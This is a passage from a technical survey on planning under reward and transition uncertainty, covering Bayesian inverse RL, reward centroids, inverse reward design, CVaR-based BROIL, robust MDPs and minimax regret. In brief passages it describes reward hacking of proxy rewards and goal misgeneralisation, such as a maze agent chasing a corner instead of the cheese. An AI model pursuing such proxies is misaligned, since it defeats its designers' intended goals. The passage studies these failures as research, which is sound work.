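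If the patch in the grid has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless, the mean penalty is 0.5. A planner given this number takes the straight route, which has the highest expected return, 6.5. An agent that knew the true penalty would get 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 on average, so the expected regrets of the straight, middle and outer routes are 0.9, 1.9 and 5.4.

### What the average hides

The planner receives only the expected penalty, 0.5. This number is the same whether the penalty is certain to be 0.5 or has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being 500 and is otherwise zero, so the agent goes straight in both cases. In the first case it always gets 6.5, and in the second it has a small chance of getting −1,492.

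*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with a navigation task in which a robot can cross a grey area that might be grass with mud or holes underneath. Crossing adds 40 or 50 to the reward with a total probability of 70 per cent, makes no difference with a probability of 20 per cent, and subtracts 40 or 500 with a probability of 5 per cent each. The average is a gain of 5, so a planner that uses the mean reward sends the robot across.

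Averaging also makes the result depend on probabilities that may be hard to defend. In the grid, the straight route is best when the mean penalty is below 1, which is when the chance of harm is below 20 per cent. Two designers who estimated that chance at 15 and 25 per cent would send the agent along different routes.

Evidence can sometimes settle such a disagreement. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a prior over rewards, multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the observed behaviour under that candidate, and rescales the results to give the posterior. Suppose a demonstrator takes each route in the grid with a probability proportional to exp(return / 2). The demonstrator then has a 26 per cent chance of taking the middle route if the patch is harmless and a 37 per cent chance if it is harmful. Seeing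 one walk along the middle route raises the probability that the patch is harmful from 10 to 14 per cent. A second walk raises it to 19 per cent and a third to 25, at which point the planner abandons the straight route. Someone who started at 1 per cent would need to see nine such walks before abandoning it.

Demonstrations from a grid without a patch fit both candidates equally well, so the chance of harm stays at 10 per cent even after a million walks. Wherever the reward is only partially identifiable, the prior alone determines what the agent does, despite the usual reassurance that enough data will overwhelm it.

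### Which prior, if the designer knows nothing?

To transfer a demonstrator's behaviour to a new environment, Lazzati and Metelli favour minimising expected regret under a prior, as a compromise between the optimism of best-case methods and the caution of minimax regret. They look for a prior that someone who knows nothing about the reward could use, but they object to the one Ramachandran and Amir proposed. That prior draws each entry of the reward independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, so it is uniform over a hypercube.

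The counterexample has two states with two actions each. In the first state, one action stays and the other moves to the second state. In the second state, both actions stay. An even-handed prior would make each of the four deterministic policies optimal with probability 1/4. With a discount factor close to 1, only the reward that the agent collects forever matters. Staying in the first state and taking the first action in the second is then optimal if the independently drawn rewards for the three actions that stay fall in one particular order, which has probability 1/6 (in the paper, a volume of 8/3 out of 16). By the same reasoning, leaving the first state is optimal with probability 2/3, because the second state has two chances of a high reward.

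Whether this is a bias is debatable. If the entries really were independent, a well-informed observer would also expect the agent to leave more often than not. Lazzati and Metelli themselves show that the hypercube treats all deterministic policies equally on average over randomly drawn transition models. Their argument assumes that someone who knows nothing should have no expectation about what the expert will do, but giving every policy equal weight is also a choice.

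Their replacement prior achieves this equality. Every reward for which a given deterministic policy is optimal can be written as

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − g(s, a).

Here v(s) is the best achievable value from state s, and g(s, a) is the value the agent loses by taking a instead of the policy's own action, so it is zero for that action and nonnegative for the others. The new prior is still uniform over rewards, but it bounds v and g instead of the entries of r. Converting v and g into r scales volumes by a factor that depends on the policy. Lazzati and Metelli adjust the bound on v for each policy to cancel that factor, which gives all deterministic policies the same probability.

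### Reward centroids

Lazzati and Metelli call the mean of the compatible rewards under this prior the reward centroid. The bounds on v are symmetric around zero, so its mean is zero. The loss g averages half its bound for every action the expert avoids. The mean reward is therefore 0 for the expert's actions and the same negative number for all others, and rescaling turns these values into 1 and 0. In a state that the expert never visits, each of the A actions is equally likely to be the best, so each gets 1/A.

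The same approach works for noisy experts that are either maximum-entropy (they maximise return plus a bonus for randomness) or Boltzmann-rational. The centroids are as follows, where π_E is the expert's policy.

| Assumed expert | Centroid reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 if the expert takes a, 0 if the expert takes another action, 1/A if the expert never visits s |
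| Maximum entropy | log π_E(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π_E(a \| s) minus the log-probability of the expert's most likely action in s |

For the noisy experts, all compatible rewards differ only by potential shaping computed with the old transition model. The shaping terms average to zero, which leaves the logarithm. Unlike the formula for an optimal expert, these two formulas require the expert to reach every state and to take every action with at least some minimum probability. If the expert is of the assumed kind, planning with the centroid in the expert's own environment gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

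An optimal expert is also much cheaper to learn from, because one visit to a state reveals the action. Suppose the expert visits n states, and a single trajectory reaches the rarest of them with probability p. Lazzati and Metelli prove that ln(n/δ)/p trajectories give the exact centroid with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 states and p and δ both at 0.05, this is about 150 trajectories. For a maximum-entropy expert, the program has to estimate probabilities, and the bound becomes

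16 · ln²(4SA/δ) / (p · ε² · π_min),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the error allowed in any entry and π_min is the smallest action probability. With five actions, π_min at 0.05 and ε at 0.5, it comes to about 2.9 million trajectories. The Boltzmann bound is more than twice as large. (Both bounds assume trajectories at least as long as the number of states.) These numbers are sufficient, not necessary, but they suggest that the noisy formulas need plentiful data or a small environment.

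### Paying the agent to repeat the expert

The table also shows that the centroid reward is highest for whatever the expert did. This is the main weakness of centroids, because an agent that plans with such a reward tries to repeat the expert's actions, as it does in Lazzati and Metelli's own simulations. Averaging has removed the information about where the expert was trying to go, which was in the value function v.

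Suppose a demonstrator walks the middle route in the grid and then stays at the goal. Somebody then builds a walkway that carries anyone who steps right from the start directly to the goal. Taking it gives a return of 11. The centroid gives 0 for that step, because the demonstrator went up, and 1 for each of the nine steps at the goal afterwards. Repeating the middle route scores 1 on all ten steps. The agent therefore ignores the walkway and walks through the patch cell for a true return of 6 − c, where c is the patch penalty.

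The problem comes more from leaving every entry of the reward free than from averaging. If the designer knows that the goal is worth 12 wherever the agent comes from, and only the penalty c is unknown, the demonstration limits c to between 1 and 4. The average under a uniform distribution over that range is 2.5, and a planner with that penalty takes the walkway immediately.

Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had already considered the log-policy reward, found that it could cause errors in new environments, and added assumptions in response. Lazzati and Metelli reply that their reward minimises the average error for someone who has no further assumptions to add. But that claim depends on the new prior, which they built from the demonstrator's transition model. They prove that this prior can favour some policies over others in a different environment, which is where the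 centroid is supposed to help. Treating policies equally is therefore a rather weak reason to prefer this prior when the agent moves to a new environment.

### A written reward as evidence

Like demonstrations, a proxy reward written by a designer can update a prior. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and chose a proxy that leads to good behaviour there. The proxy is then evidence about the true reward, but only as far as that environment tested the proxy.

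Rewards in their model are weighted sums of features. Let w̃ be the weights of the proxy and φ̃ the feature counts that an agent collects, on average, by following the proxy in the training environment. If the true weights are w, the designer writes w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The normalising constant Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ̃′) over all the proxies that the designer could have written, with φ̃′ for the feature counts each would produce. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior. Without Z(w), a candidate reward that scores every trajectory highly would look probable whatever the designer had written. With it, only the comparison with other proxies counts.

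Suppose the designer in the grid example chooses among three proxies, one leading to each route, with β = 0.5, and sets the patch penalty to 0, which leads to the straight route. If the designer was working with a grid that included the patch, the probability of this choice is 71 per cent when the patch is harmless and 0.7 per cent when it is harmful, so the chance of harm falls from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If the grid had no patch, all three proxies would have produced the same walk. Each proxy is then equally probable whether or not the patch is harmful, so the choice of 0 gives no evidence about harm, and the chance of harm stays at 10 per cent.

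*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as random and the proxy as an approximation of it. However, it assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. This would rule out a designer who tailored the proxy to the environment, and inverse reward design is informative because of such tailoring.

Z(w) is hard to compute because the program must solve a planning problem for each proxy in the sum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a random sample of proxies. The other sums over trajectories instead, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The program plans with the proxy in the training environment, treats the resulting behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from those demonstrations. A larger β represents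 more confidence in the designer.

### Planning for the worst sample

Planning with the posterior mean would discard the uncertainty that inverse reward design infers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw weights w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose worst return over these samples is highest. This is maximin over a randomly sampled list of rewards, so it also needs a common zero point. They try three: the value of the starting state, the feature counts from training, and a measure of how much reward is available in the whole environment. The training counts worked best in their tests. With these as the zero point, the agent maximises its smallest improvement over the behaviour the proxy produced in training.

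Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare taking the minimum over samples once for the whole trajectory with taking it separately at each step. Minimising at each step is more cautious. If grass is bad in one sample and mud is bad in another, the agent treats both as bad, even though they are not both bad in any single sample. But this method was much more reliable in practice. They suspect this is because their approximate samples seldom included one in which every kind of terrain was bad.

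A drawback of this rule is that the posterior probabilities influence the plan only through which samples are drawn. With a 10 per cent chance of harm in the grid, two samples include the harmful reward 19 per cent of the time and twenty samples 88 per cent of the time. The agent takes the outer route if the harmful reward is among the samples and the straight route otherwise, so the number of samples determines how cautious it is.

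The rule kept agents away from lava that the designer had forgotten to penalise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would also keep them away from an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest asking the designer about unfamiliar things. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly uses further feedback to correct a written proxy. In its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, people compare trajectories from the proxy-trained policy with trajectories from a reference policy. The method then corrects the proxy only for transitions that the proxy had wrongly given a high reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) leaves the proxy unchanged and aims to weaken learning updates where the proxy is likely to be badly wrong.

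### Mixing the mean with the bad tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the probabilities directly. Their method, BROIL, maximises a mixture of expected return and CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of the probability:

λ · E[ d · r ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR(d).

When λ is 1, the agent plans with the mean reward, and when λ is 0, it maximises CVaR alone. With α = 0.2 and a 10 per cent chance of harm, the objective in the grid is 0.5 + 6λ for the straight route, 3.5 + 2λ for the middle route and 2 for the outer route. The agent takes the middle route when λ is below 0.75 and the straight route when it is above 0.75.

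With samples r₁, …, r_N from the posterior and probabilities p₁, …, p_N, this is again a linear program. It needs an extra variable y for the threshold of the bad tail and one variable zᵢ for each sample's shortfall below it:

maximise λ Σᵢ pᵢ (d · rᵢ) + (1 − λ) ( y − Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ / α )

subject to zᵢ ≥ y − d · rᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and d in D.

The percentile criterion has no such program, and optimising it is NP-hard. Brown and colleagues report that BROIL solves problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Obtaining the posterior samples is a separate step and usually takes longer.

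The first test concerns a machine that ages through four states. In each state, the owner can replace parts, at a roughly known cost, or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the distribution of possible costs has a longer tail as the machine ages. The best policy for the mean reward never replaces parts. With λ at 0 and the tail set to the worst 1 per cent, the policy always replaces parts in the oldest state and sometimes replaces them in the two states before it. Policies found with intermediate values of λ had slightly lower expected returns but much better returns in the tail.

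In the second test, an agent sees one demonstration that stays on white cells and avoids red ones, then has to act in a corner the demonstration didn't cover. Brown and colleagues apply CVaR either to the return itself or to the improvement over the demonstrator. At λ = 0, the agent using the return takes a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells also carry a penalty in some posterior samples, which makes a long detour risky too. The agent using the improvement avoids red completely. The demonstrator walked only on white cells, so a penalty on them lowers the demonstrator's return as well and mostly cancels out in the comparison. The choice between return and improvement thus affected the behaviour at least as much as λ did.

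BROIL also beat an earlier maximin method and a method that ignores risk, on both expected return and CVaR. But Brown and colleagues evaluated all three on the same posterior that BROIL had used for optimisation. No policy can beat BROIL on its own objective there, so the comparison provides little evidence of how the methods would perform under a true reward.

### Larger problems

The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known transition model. Javed and colleagues remove both requirements with PG-BROIL, a policy-gradient version that improves a policy in small steps using recorded trial runs. In each round, it scores the same runs under all N sampled rewards and identifies the rewards under which the policy's scores fall in the bad tail. It then updates the policy with more weight on those rewards. Sampling more rewards requires more computation but no additional runs.

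In one task, a simulated robot should collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of a grey border. It learns this from only three comparisons between demonstrations. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode, planning with the mean reward of the same posterior collected 1.6, and the best other method collected 3.4. Under the mean reward, standing in the white area scored about as well as collecting rubbish, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Standing there scored badly under many of the rewards sampled from the posterior, so a policy that also had to do well under those had to collect rubbish.

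In a second task, a robot arm has to reach a target near a region that no demonstration had entered. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode in that region, compared with 13.5 for the policy trained on the mean reward, and both spent about as long at the target. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 24, and no other method scored more than 2. These gains are large, but Javed and colleagues ran the last two tasks with only three random seeds, and for the rubbish and boxing tasks they report results for the best λ they tried. That was 0.8 for rubbish and 0.3 for boxing, so a user couldn't reuse one task's value for the other. Training also became unstable near λ = 0. In the navigation task with the grey area, the policy for λ = 0 was worse than the one for 0.2 on both expected return and CVaR.

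A more recent test is less favourable to risk aversion. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) introduce QVIRL, a method meant to reduce the computation needed to obtain a posterior. It learns a distribution over the long-run values of actions instead of over rewards, because computing a reward from these values takes one step, whereas computing the values from a reward requires solving a planning problem. They compared QVIRL with ValueWalk, a slow method that samples from the true posterior, and AVRIL, an older fast approximation. Each method produced one policy for its mean reward and one for the CVaR of the worst tenth. The table gives averages over 100 random gridworlds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward.

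| Posterior | Policy planned for | Return under the true reward | Average over the worst tenth of the ValueWalk posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Mean | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 14.0 |

Using CVaR to plan for the bad tail made hardly any difference with ValueWalk's good posterior. Even results in the bad tail changed by no more than the standard errors. With AVRIL's poor posterior, it turned a policy worse than random into a mediocre one. AVRIL was badly overconfident, with 90 per cent intervals that contained the true reward only 52 per cent of the time. Caution seems to have helped mainly by compensating for a bad posterior. But these worlds had random Gaussian rewards in every state, with no rare disaster like the one Javed and colleagues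 built into their navigation task. CVaR should matter most when such disasters are possible.

QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from screen pixels, scoring close to a strong imitation method that provides no posterior. Bajgar and colleagues didn't test risk-averse policies on these games.

### When the probabilities are in doubt

If the posterior is too wide to support a decision, the agent can ask for more demonstrations. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) replaces expected regret with a stricter target, which requires the regret to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior. In the grid with a 10 per cent chance of harm, the middle route meets this target for ε = 2 and any δ. None of the three routes meets it for ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, so the agent has to learn more.

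One active-learning method requests a demonstration from the starting state where it is expected to reveal most about where the current policy loses return. An earlier rule requested demonstrations wherever the expert's actions were hardest to predict. It could get stuck on a state in which several actions are equally good, because the expert's choice there remains unpredictable however many demonstrations the agent sees. The new method has a bound on the expected number of demonstrations, the first for active learning from a noisy expert. The quantity it targets still depends on the posterior, and therefore on the prior wherever demonstrations are uninformative.

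Another response is to use a set of priors instead of one. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests this with agents that plan from a fixed dataset in which one hazardous cell appears only a few times. An agent that maximised expected reward under the single best estimate always drove into the hazard. Applying CVaR to the same estimate helped only once the data contained enough visits to the cell, because an estimate that misses the danger includes no bad outcomes for CVaR to act on. An agent that applied CVaR to a whole set of plausible probabilities always avoided the hazard.

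A designer can do something similar in the grid. If they won't commit to a 10 per cent chance of harm but are confident that it lies between 1 and 30 per cent, they can compare each route's lowest expected return over that range. The lowest expected returns are 3.5 for the straight route, 4.5 for the middle route and 2 for the outer route, so the agent takes the middle route.

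## What changes when the transition model is uncertain as well?

Planning with the average reward works because a policy's return is linear in the reward. The return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so an agent that is also unsure how the world responds to its actions can't simply average the candidate models.

A machine with two states is enough to show this. It is a variant of an example from Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. In each step that the machine works, it earns 1, and it has an even chance of being idle in the next step. In each idle step it earns nothing and restarts with probability x. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected returns from the two states satisfy

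V(idle) = 0.9 [ x · V(working) + (1 − x) · V(idle) ]

V(working) = 1 + 0.9 [ 0.5 · V(working) + 0.5 · V(idle) ],

which gives V(idle) = 0.9x / (0.055 + 0.09x). A machine that starts idle returns 0 if x is 0, 4.5 if x is 0.5 and 6.2 if x is 1. If x is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected return is 3.1, but a planner that uses the average model, with x at 0.5, expects 4.5.

The return curves in this way because the machine can come back to the idle state, where the same unknown x applies again. Abate and colleagues prove that when only one state's transition probabilities vary, the return is a ratio of two linear functions. The denominator accounts for the chance of coming back to that state.

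The occupancy measure now depends on the unknown transition model as well as the policy. Since the machine earns 1 per working step, its return equals its discounted number of working steps, out of a total of 10, and this number changes with x even if the policy doesn't. The transition probabilities multiply the visit counts in the flow equations, so a different model gives a different polytope. The agent has to choose a policy without knowing which occupancy measure it leads to, so the earlier linear programs, which choose an occupancy measure directly, no longer apply.

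### Rectangular sets of models

Maximin now means choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return over a set of transition models. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) cites a proof that even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general. The best policy may also have to randomise and remember the past, since earlier transitions are evidence about which model is true.

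Most research therefore assumes rectangularity, which comes in two forms. Under state-action rectangularity, each pair of state and action has its own set 𝒫(s, a) of possible next-state distributions, and the true distribution for one pair puts no constraint on any other. An imaginary adversary can then choose the worst distribution for each pair separately, and dynamic programming works again:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }.

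This is the robust Bellman equation. A planner can solve it by starting with zeros and applying the right-hand side repeatedly.

Suppose the machine's operator can choose between a standard restart, which works with probability 0.3, and a new one, which works with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Working is worth more than being idle, so the worst case for the new restart is always a success probability of 0.1. Over successive iterations, the value of the idle state rises from 0 to 0.27 to 0.56 and eventually settles at 3.29, while the value of the working state settles at 4.51. With these values, the standard restart is worth 0.9 × (0.3 × 4.51 + 0.7 × 3.29) = 3.29 and the new one 3.07, so the robust policy uses the standard restart. Always using the new one would guarantee a return of only 1.41 from the idle state.

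State rectangularity is weaker. It allows links between the actions available in one state, but still none between states. The equation becomes

V(s) = max over π(· | s) of min over p in 𝒫(s) of Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | a) V(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s) contains the possible combinations of distributions for all the actions in s. Ho and colleagues study sets in which all the actions in a state share one budget for how far their probabilities may stray from the estimates.

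For example, suppose the machine has two new restarts, each with an estimated success rate of 0.5, and the true rates fall short of these estimates by at most 0.4 in total. If the operator always uses the same restart, the adversary lowers that restart's success rate by the whole 0.4, to 0.1, and the return drops to 1.41. If the operator tosses a coin before each attempt to choose the restart, the overall success rate can't drop below 0.3, and the guaranteed return is 3.29. The adversary knows the policy but not how the coin lands. Under state-action rectangularity, both rates could fall to 0.1 at once, so tossing a coin wouldn't help.

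Under state rectangularity, an optimal policy may have to randomise, while under state-action rectangularity there is always an optimal deterministic policy. Randomising has a practical drawback in healthcare, where Grand-Clément notes that a random choice of treatment would be hard to explain. Allowing for randomisation no longer adds much computation, though. For several common kinds of state-rectangular problem, Ho and colleagues' methods are orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving the same problem with a known model.

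### When several policies have the same worst case

Maximin does not distinguish between policies with equal worst cases. In Abate and colleagues' original example, one restart works with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. If ξ is 0, the machine never restarts and every policy returns 0, so all are maximin policies. But the second restart is better for any larger ξ. When ξ is 0.5, it returns 6.2 and the first returns 4.5.

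Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy dominates it across the models in the set. They prove that at least one maximin policy is best-effort if the set is state-rectangular. Their algorithm finds all the maximin policies and keeps those with the highest best-case return. If several remain, it compares how fast their returns change as the model moves from the worst case towards the best.

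Ordinary software does not account for this. In a slippery gridworld, Abate and colleagues gave the agent two versions of every move, one with a fixed chance of slipping and one whose chance was no higher and possibly lower. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing decision processes, tended to keep whichever version came first in the input. It chose the better version in 85 to 90 per cent of states when that version came first, but in only 21 to 23 per cent when it came second. Adding the best-case step raised the share to 100 per cent in every case and increased running time by about 11 per cent on the largest grids.

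The rule doesn't worsen the worst-case result, but it only applies to exact ties, so it can't favor a policy that scores a hundredth of a point lower in the worst case and five points higher in every other case.

### One cause that affects many states

Rectangularity describes the world poorly when one unknown cause acts in many places. Suppose a courier drone takes 13 minutes to fly a leg against the wind and 7 minutes with it. The wind's direction is unknown but will stay the same all day, so the round trip takes 20 minutes either way. A rectangular model lets the wind change direction between legs, so its worst case is a headwind on both, which takes 26 minutes. A maximin planner using this model would prefer a van that always takes 23 minutes, even though the drone is certain to be faster.

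Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, propose a model in which the unknown causes are explicit. Each next-state distribution is a weighted average of a few factors,

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) · wᵢ(s′),

with known weights uᵢ and unknown distributions wᵢ. If two states depend on the same factor, the adversary has to choose that factor once for both. As long as the factors vary independently of one another, robust value iteration still finds an optimal policy efficiently, and some optimal policy is deterministic. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's two numerical examples, this policy had a better worst case than the policy for a state-rectangular set, and it also did better under the estimated model.

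The factor model doesn't suit the drone problem, however. A factor is a distribution over next states, so two states can share one only if they can lead to the same next states. Wind pushes drones at opposite ends of a city towards entirely different cells. The model suits problems such as the progress of a disease, where patients in different conditions may all move to the same few worse conditions.

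There may be no general way around this. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the two forms of rectangularity are essentially the only structures for which dynamic programming works whatever the rewards are.

### Regret over a list of models

A designer can keep the links between states by listing one complete model for each possible wind and minimising the largest regret over those models instead of over a set of reward functions.

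When the transition model is uncertain, maximin and minimax regret can choose different restarts. If the new restart works with probability 0.9, using it returns 5.96, so the standard restart has a regret of 2.66. If the new restart works with probability 0.1, it has a regret of 1.89. Maximin picks the standard restart, while minimax regret picks the new one because its largest regret is smaller.

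Rigter and colleagues show how regret builds up from step to step. They work with costs. With rewards and discounting, their regret Bellman equation reads

regret(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ gap(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · regret(s′) ],

gap(s, a) = V*(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′),

where V* is the best achievable return under the model in question. The gap is what the agent loses by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. In the machine, when the new restart works with probability 0.9, each use of the standard one loses 0.397. The machine then spends 6.71 discounted steps idle, and 6.71 × 0.397 is the regret of 2.66.

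The equation suggests a robust version in which an adversary picks the worst model at every step. Rigter and colleagues claimed in 2021 that this exactly minimises the largest regret when the uncertainties are independent. Rigter (2022) withdraws that claim in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. At each step, the method computes V* as if the model chosen for that step would hold from then on. But the adversary can choose other models later, and V* should reflect those. Rigter also cites a proof that finding the largest regret of a fixed policy is NP-hard even with independent uncertainties. So rectangularity doesn't make minimax regret tractable, as it does maximin.

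The method is still a useful approximation when uncertainties are linked. An adversary that can change the model at every step is too strong, as in the drone example, so the method overstates the largest regret. The overstatement shrinks as the models become more alike, but the bound on it can grow with the square of the expected number of steps. Rigter and colleagues weaken the adversary by making the agent commit to an n-step plan at a time, called an option, and holding the model fixed for those n steps. Multiplying n by a whole number never raises the computed bound on the largest regret, and as n grows the problem approaches the original one. However, this approach requires solving a mixed-integer program for every state, and the size of each program grows exponentially with n.

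They tested this on three problems with linked uncertainties: choosing treatments for a patient with an unknown response, crossing a disaster area with unknown obstacles, and steering an underwater glider in the Norwegian Sea. For the glider, the twelve models were hourly forecasts of the currents on 1 May 2020. Longer options clearly lowered the largest regret. With large enough n, the method beat an exact program for the best deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. It could do this because plans within an option also depend on the time step. On models not used in planning, the advantage mostly held for the patient and the disaster area but was less clear for the glider.

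### Preparing a second policy

Sometimes people learn the true model just before they act. A rescue team may get a report on which roads are blocked, but too late to train for a new plan. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, ask which k policies to prepare in advance if the team can pick the most suitable one once it knows the model:

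min over π₁, …, π_k of max over M of min over i of Regret(M, πᵢ).

They prove that this is NP-hard even for one deterministic policy, by a reduction from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem gives a list of clauses such as "x is true or y is false or z is true" and asks whether some assignment of truth values satisfies them all. Lutz and colleagues build one model per clause. The agent walks through one state per variable and chooses "true" or "false" in each. As soon as a choice satisfies the model's clause, the agent gets a reward of 1 and stops. If it reaches the end without satisfying the clause, it gets nothing. Any single clause is easy to satisfy, so the best return in each model is 1. But the agent can't tell which model it is in, so its policy is one assignment for all the clauses, and it has zero regret exactly when that assignment satisfies every one. (The proof overlooks discounting, but larger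 rewards for later states would repair it.)

Randomising wouldn't make the problem easier. A randomised policy with no regret must satisfy every clause with certainty, so any assignment it might draw solves the 3-SAT problem. But when the transition model is known and the list of rewards is finite, minimax regret can be computed with a linear program.

Their exact algorithm, KAPS, consists of two nested searches. The outer search divides the models into k groups, starting with the models that conflict most, and the inner search looks for the best policy for each group. The inner search gradually fixes or forbids actions. At each stage, it finds the best policy still allowed for each model separately. If some model still has more regret than the best complete policy found so far, the search abandons that branch. The outer search can abandon a group early because adding models to it never lowers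 its regret.

Lutz and colleagues first compared KAPS with older methods for a single policy, with a five-minute limit. The table gives the largest regret for some of their benchmarks. The uncertainty is about wind in Cliff Walking, obstacles and a swamp in Disaster Rescue, holes in Frozen Lake, and weather and passengers in Taxi.

| Benchmark | States | Models | Rigter and colleagues, three-step options | Mixed-integer program | KAPS |
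|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 35 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Disaster Rescue | 32 | 12 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Disaster Rescue, large | 100 | 20 | 1.18 | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 6 × 6 | 36 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

KAPS proved its policy optimal in nine of the 13 instances, and the mixed-integer program did so in three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rigter and colleagues' method, because one of its strengths was dependence on time, and every method had to produce a policy that ignores the time step.

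On every benchmark, regret fell most when a second policy was added, raising k from 1 to 2. In the 4 × 4 Frozen Lake, where reaching the goal is worth 1, the best single policy had a regret of 1.00, which means it almost never reaches the goal in some layout where the goal can be reached. One layout has a hole just to the left of the goal and another has one just above it, so no single route to the goal is safe in both. With two policies, regret was zero there and in Dynamic Power Management, a benchmark about when a device should sleep, and much lower than with one policy on the other benchmarks. Adding more policies helped less and less.

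A second policy would help just as much in the grid with the doubtful patch if somebody found out whether the patch is harmful before the walk begins. The straight and outer routes together would then have no regret, while the best single route has a regret of 2. But it is much harder to find out which candidate reward is true than which roads are blocked, and the second policy is useless if nobody can find out.

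*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) learns a representation in advance instead of a list of policies. The representation estimates the long-run value of each action from two sets of weights, one describing the reward and one describing the transitions, so an agent that learns both sets can act without further training. The estimate is linear in the reward weights. For new transition weights, it is exact only for the first step, because later steps still follow the transitions that the representation learned from. In grid tests with unseen combinations of reward and transitions, policy accuracy was 93.6 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for a method that adapts only to rewards. Despite its name, the method aims for good average performance and does not give the kind of worst-case guarantee that maximin does.

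### Training on many environments

Minimax regret over many environments may also prevent goal misgeneralisation. This happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, because that goal and the intended one led to the same behaviour in training.

Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner has an average return of 0.999, so a training process that stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible may well produce this mouse. If the cheese can be anywhere after training, the mouse will rarely find it.

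The corner-seeking mouse has a largest regret of 1, however rare the mazes are where the cheese is not in the corner, because in those mazes it gets 0 when it could have got 1. A mouse that looks for the cheese has a largest regret of 0, so a training process that comes within 0.01 of the smallest possible largest regret can't produce the corner-seeking mouse. This guarantee still holds if the mazes occur with different frequencies, because an average regret can't exceed the largest one.

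Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove more generally that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises expected return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In their experiments with randomly generated gridworlds, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the wrong goal in new ones. Methods that search for high-regret levels to train on were more robust, though they didn't always find the minimax-regret policy.

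That gap between theorem and experiment is expected. To compute regret, a training program needs the best possible return in each level, which it usually has to estimate. It also has to find the rare levels that matter. If the generator never puts cheese outside the corner, both mice have zero regret and the method can't distinguish them.

The guarantee is also weak when the smallest achievable regret is large. In the 4 × 4 Frozen Lake, where the agent can't see which layout it is in, the smallest achievable regret is 1.00, and a policy with regret within 0.01 of that may be worthless. Unlike the designer of the grid, the trainer must also know the true reward and be able to compute it in every training level. If the trainer uses a proxy that ignores a harmful patch, minimax regret will produce an agent that reliably pursues the proxy in every environment.

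## How can a proxy reward and a trusted policy bound the loss?

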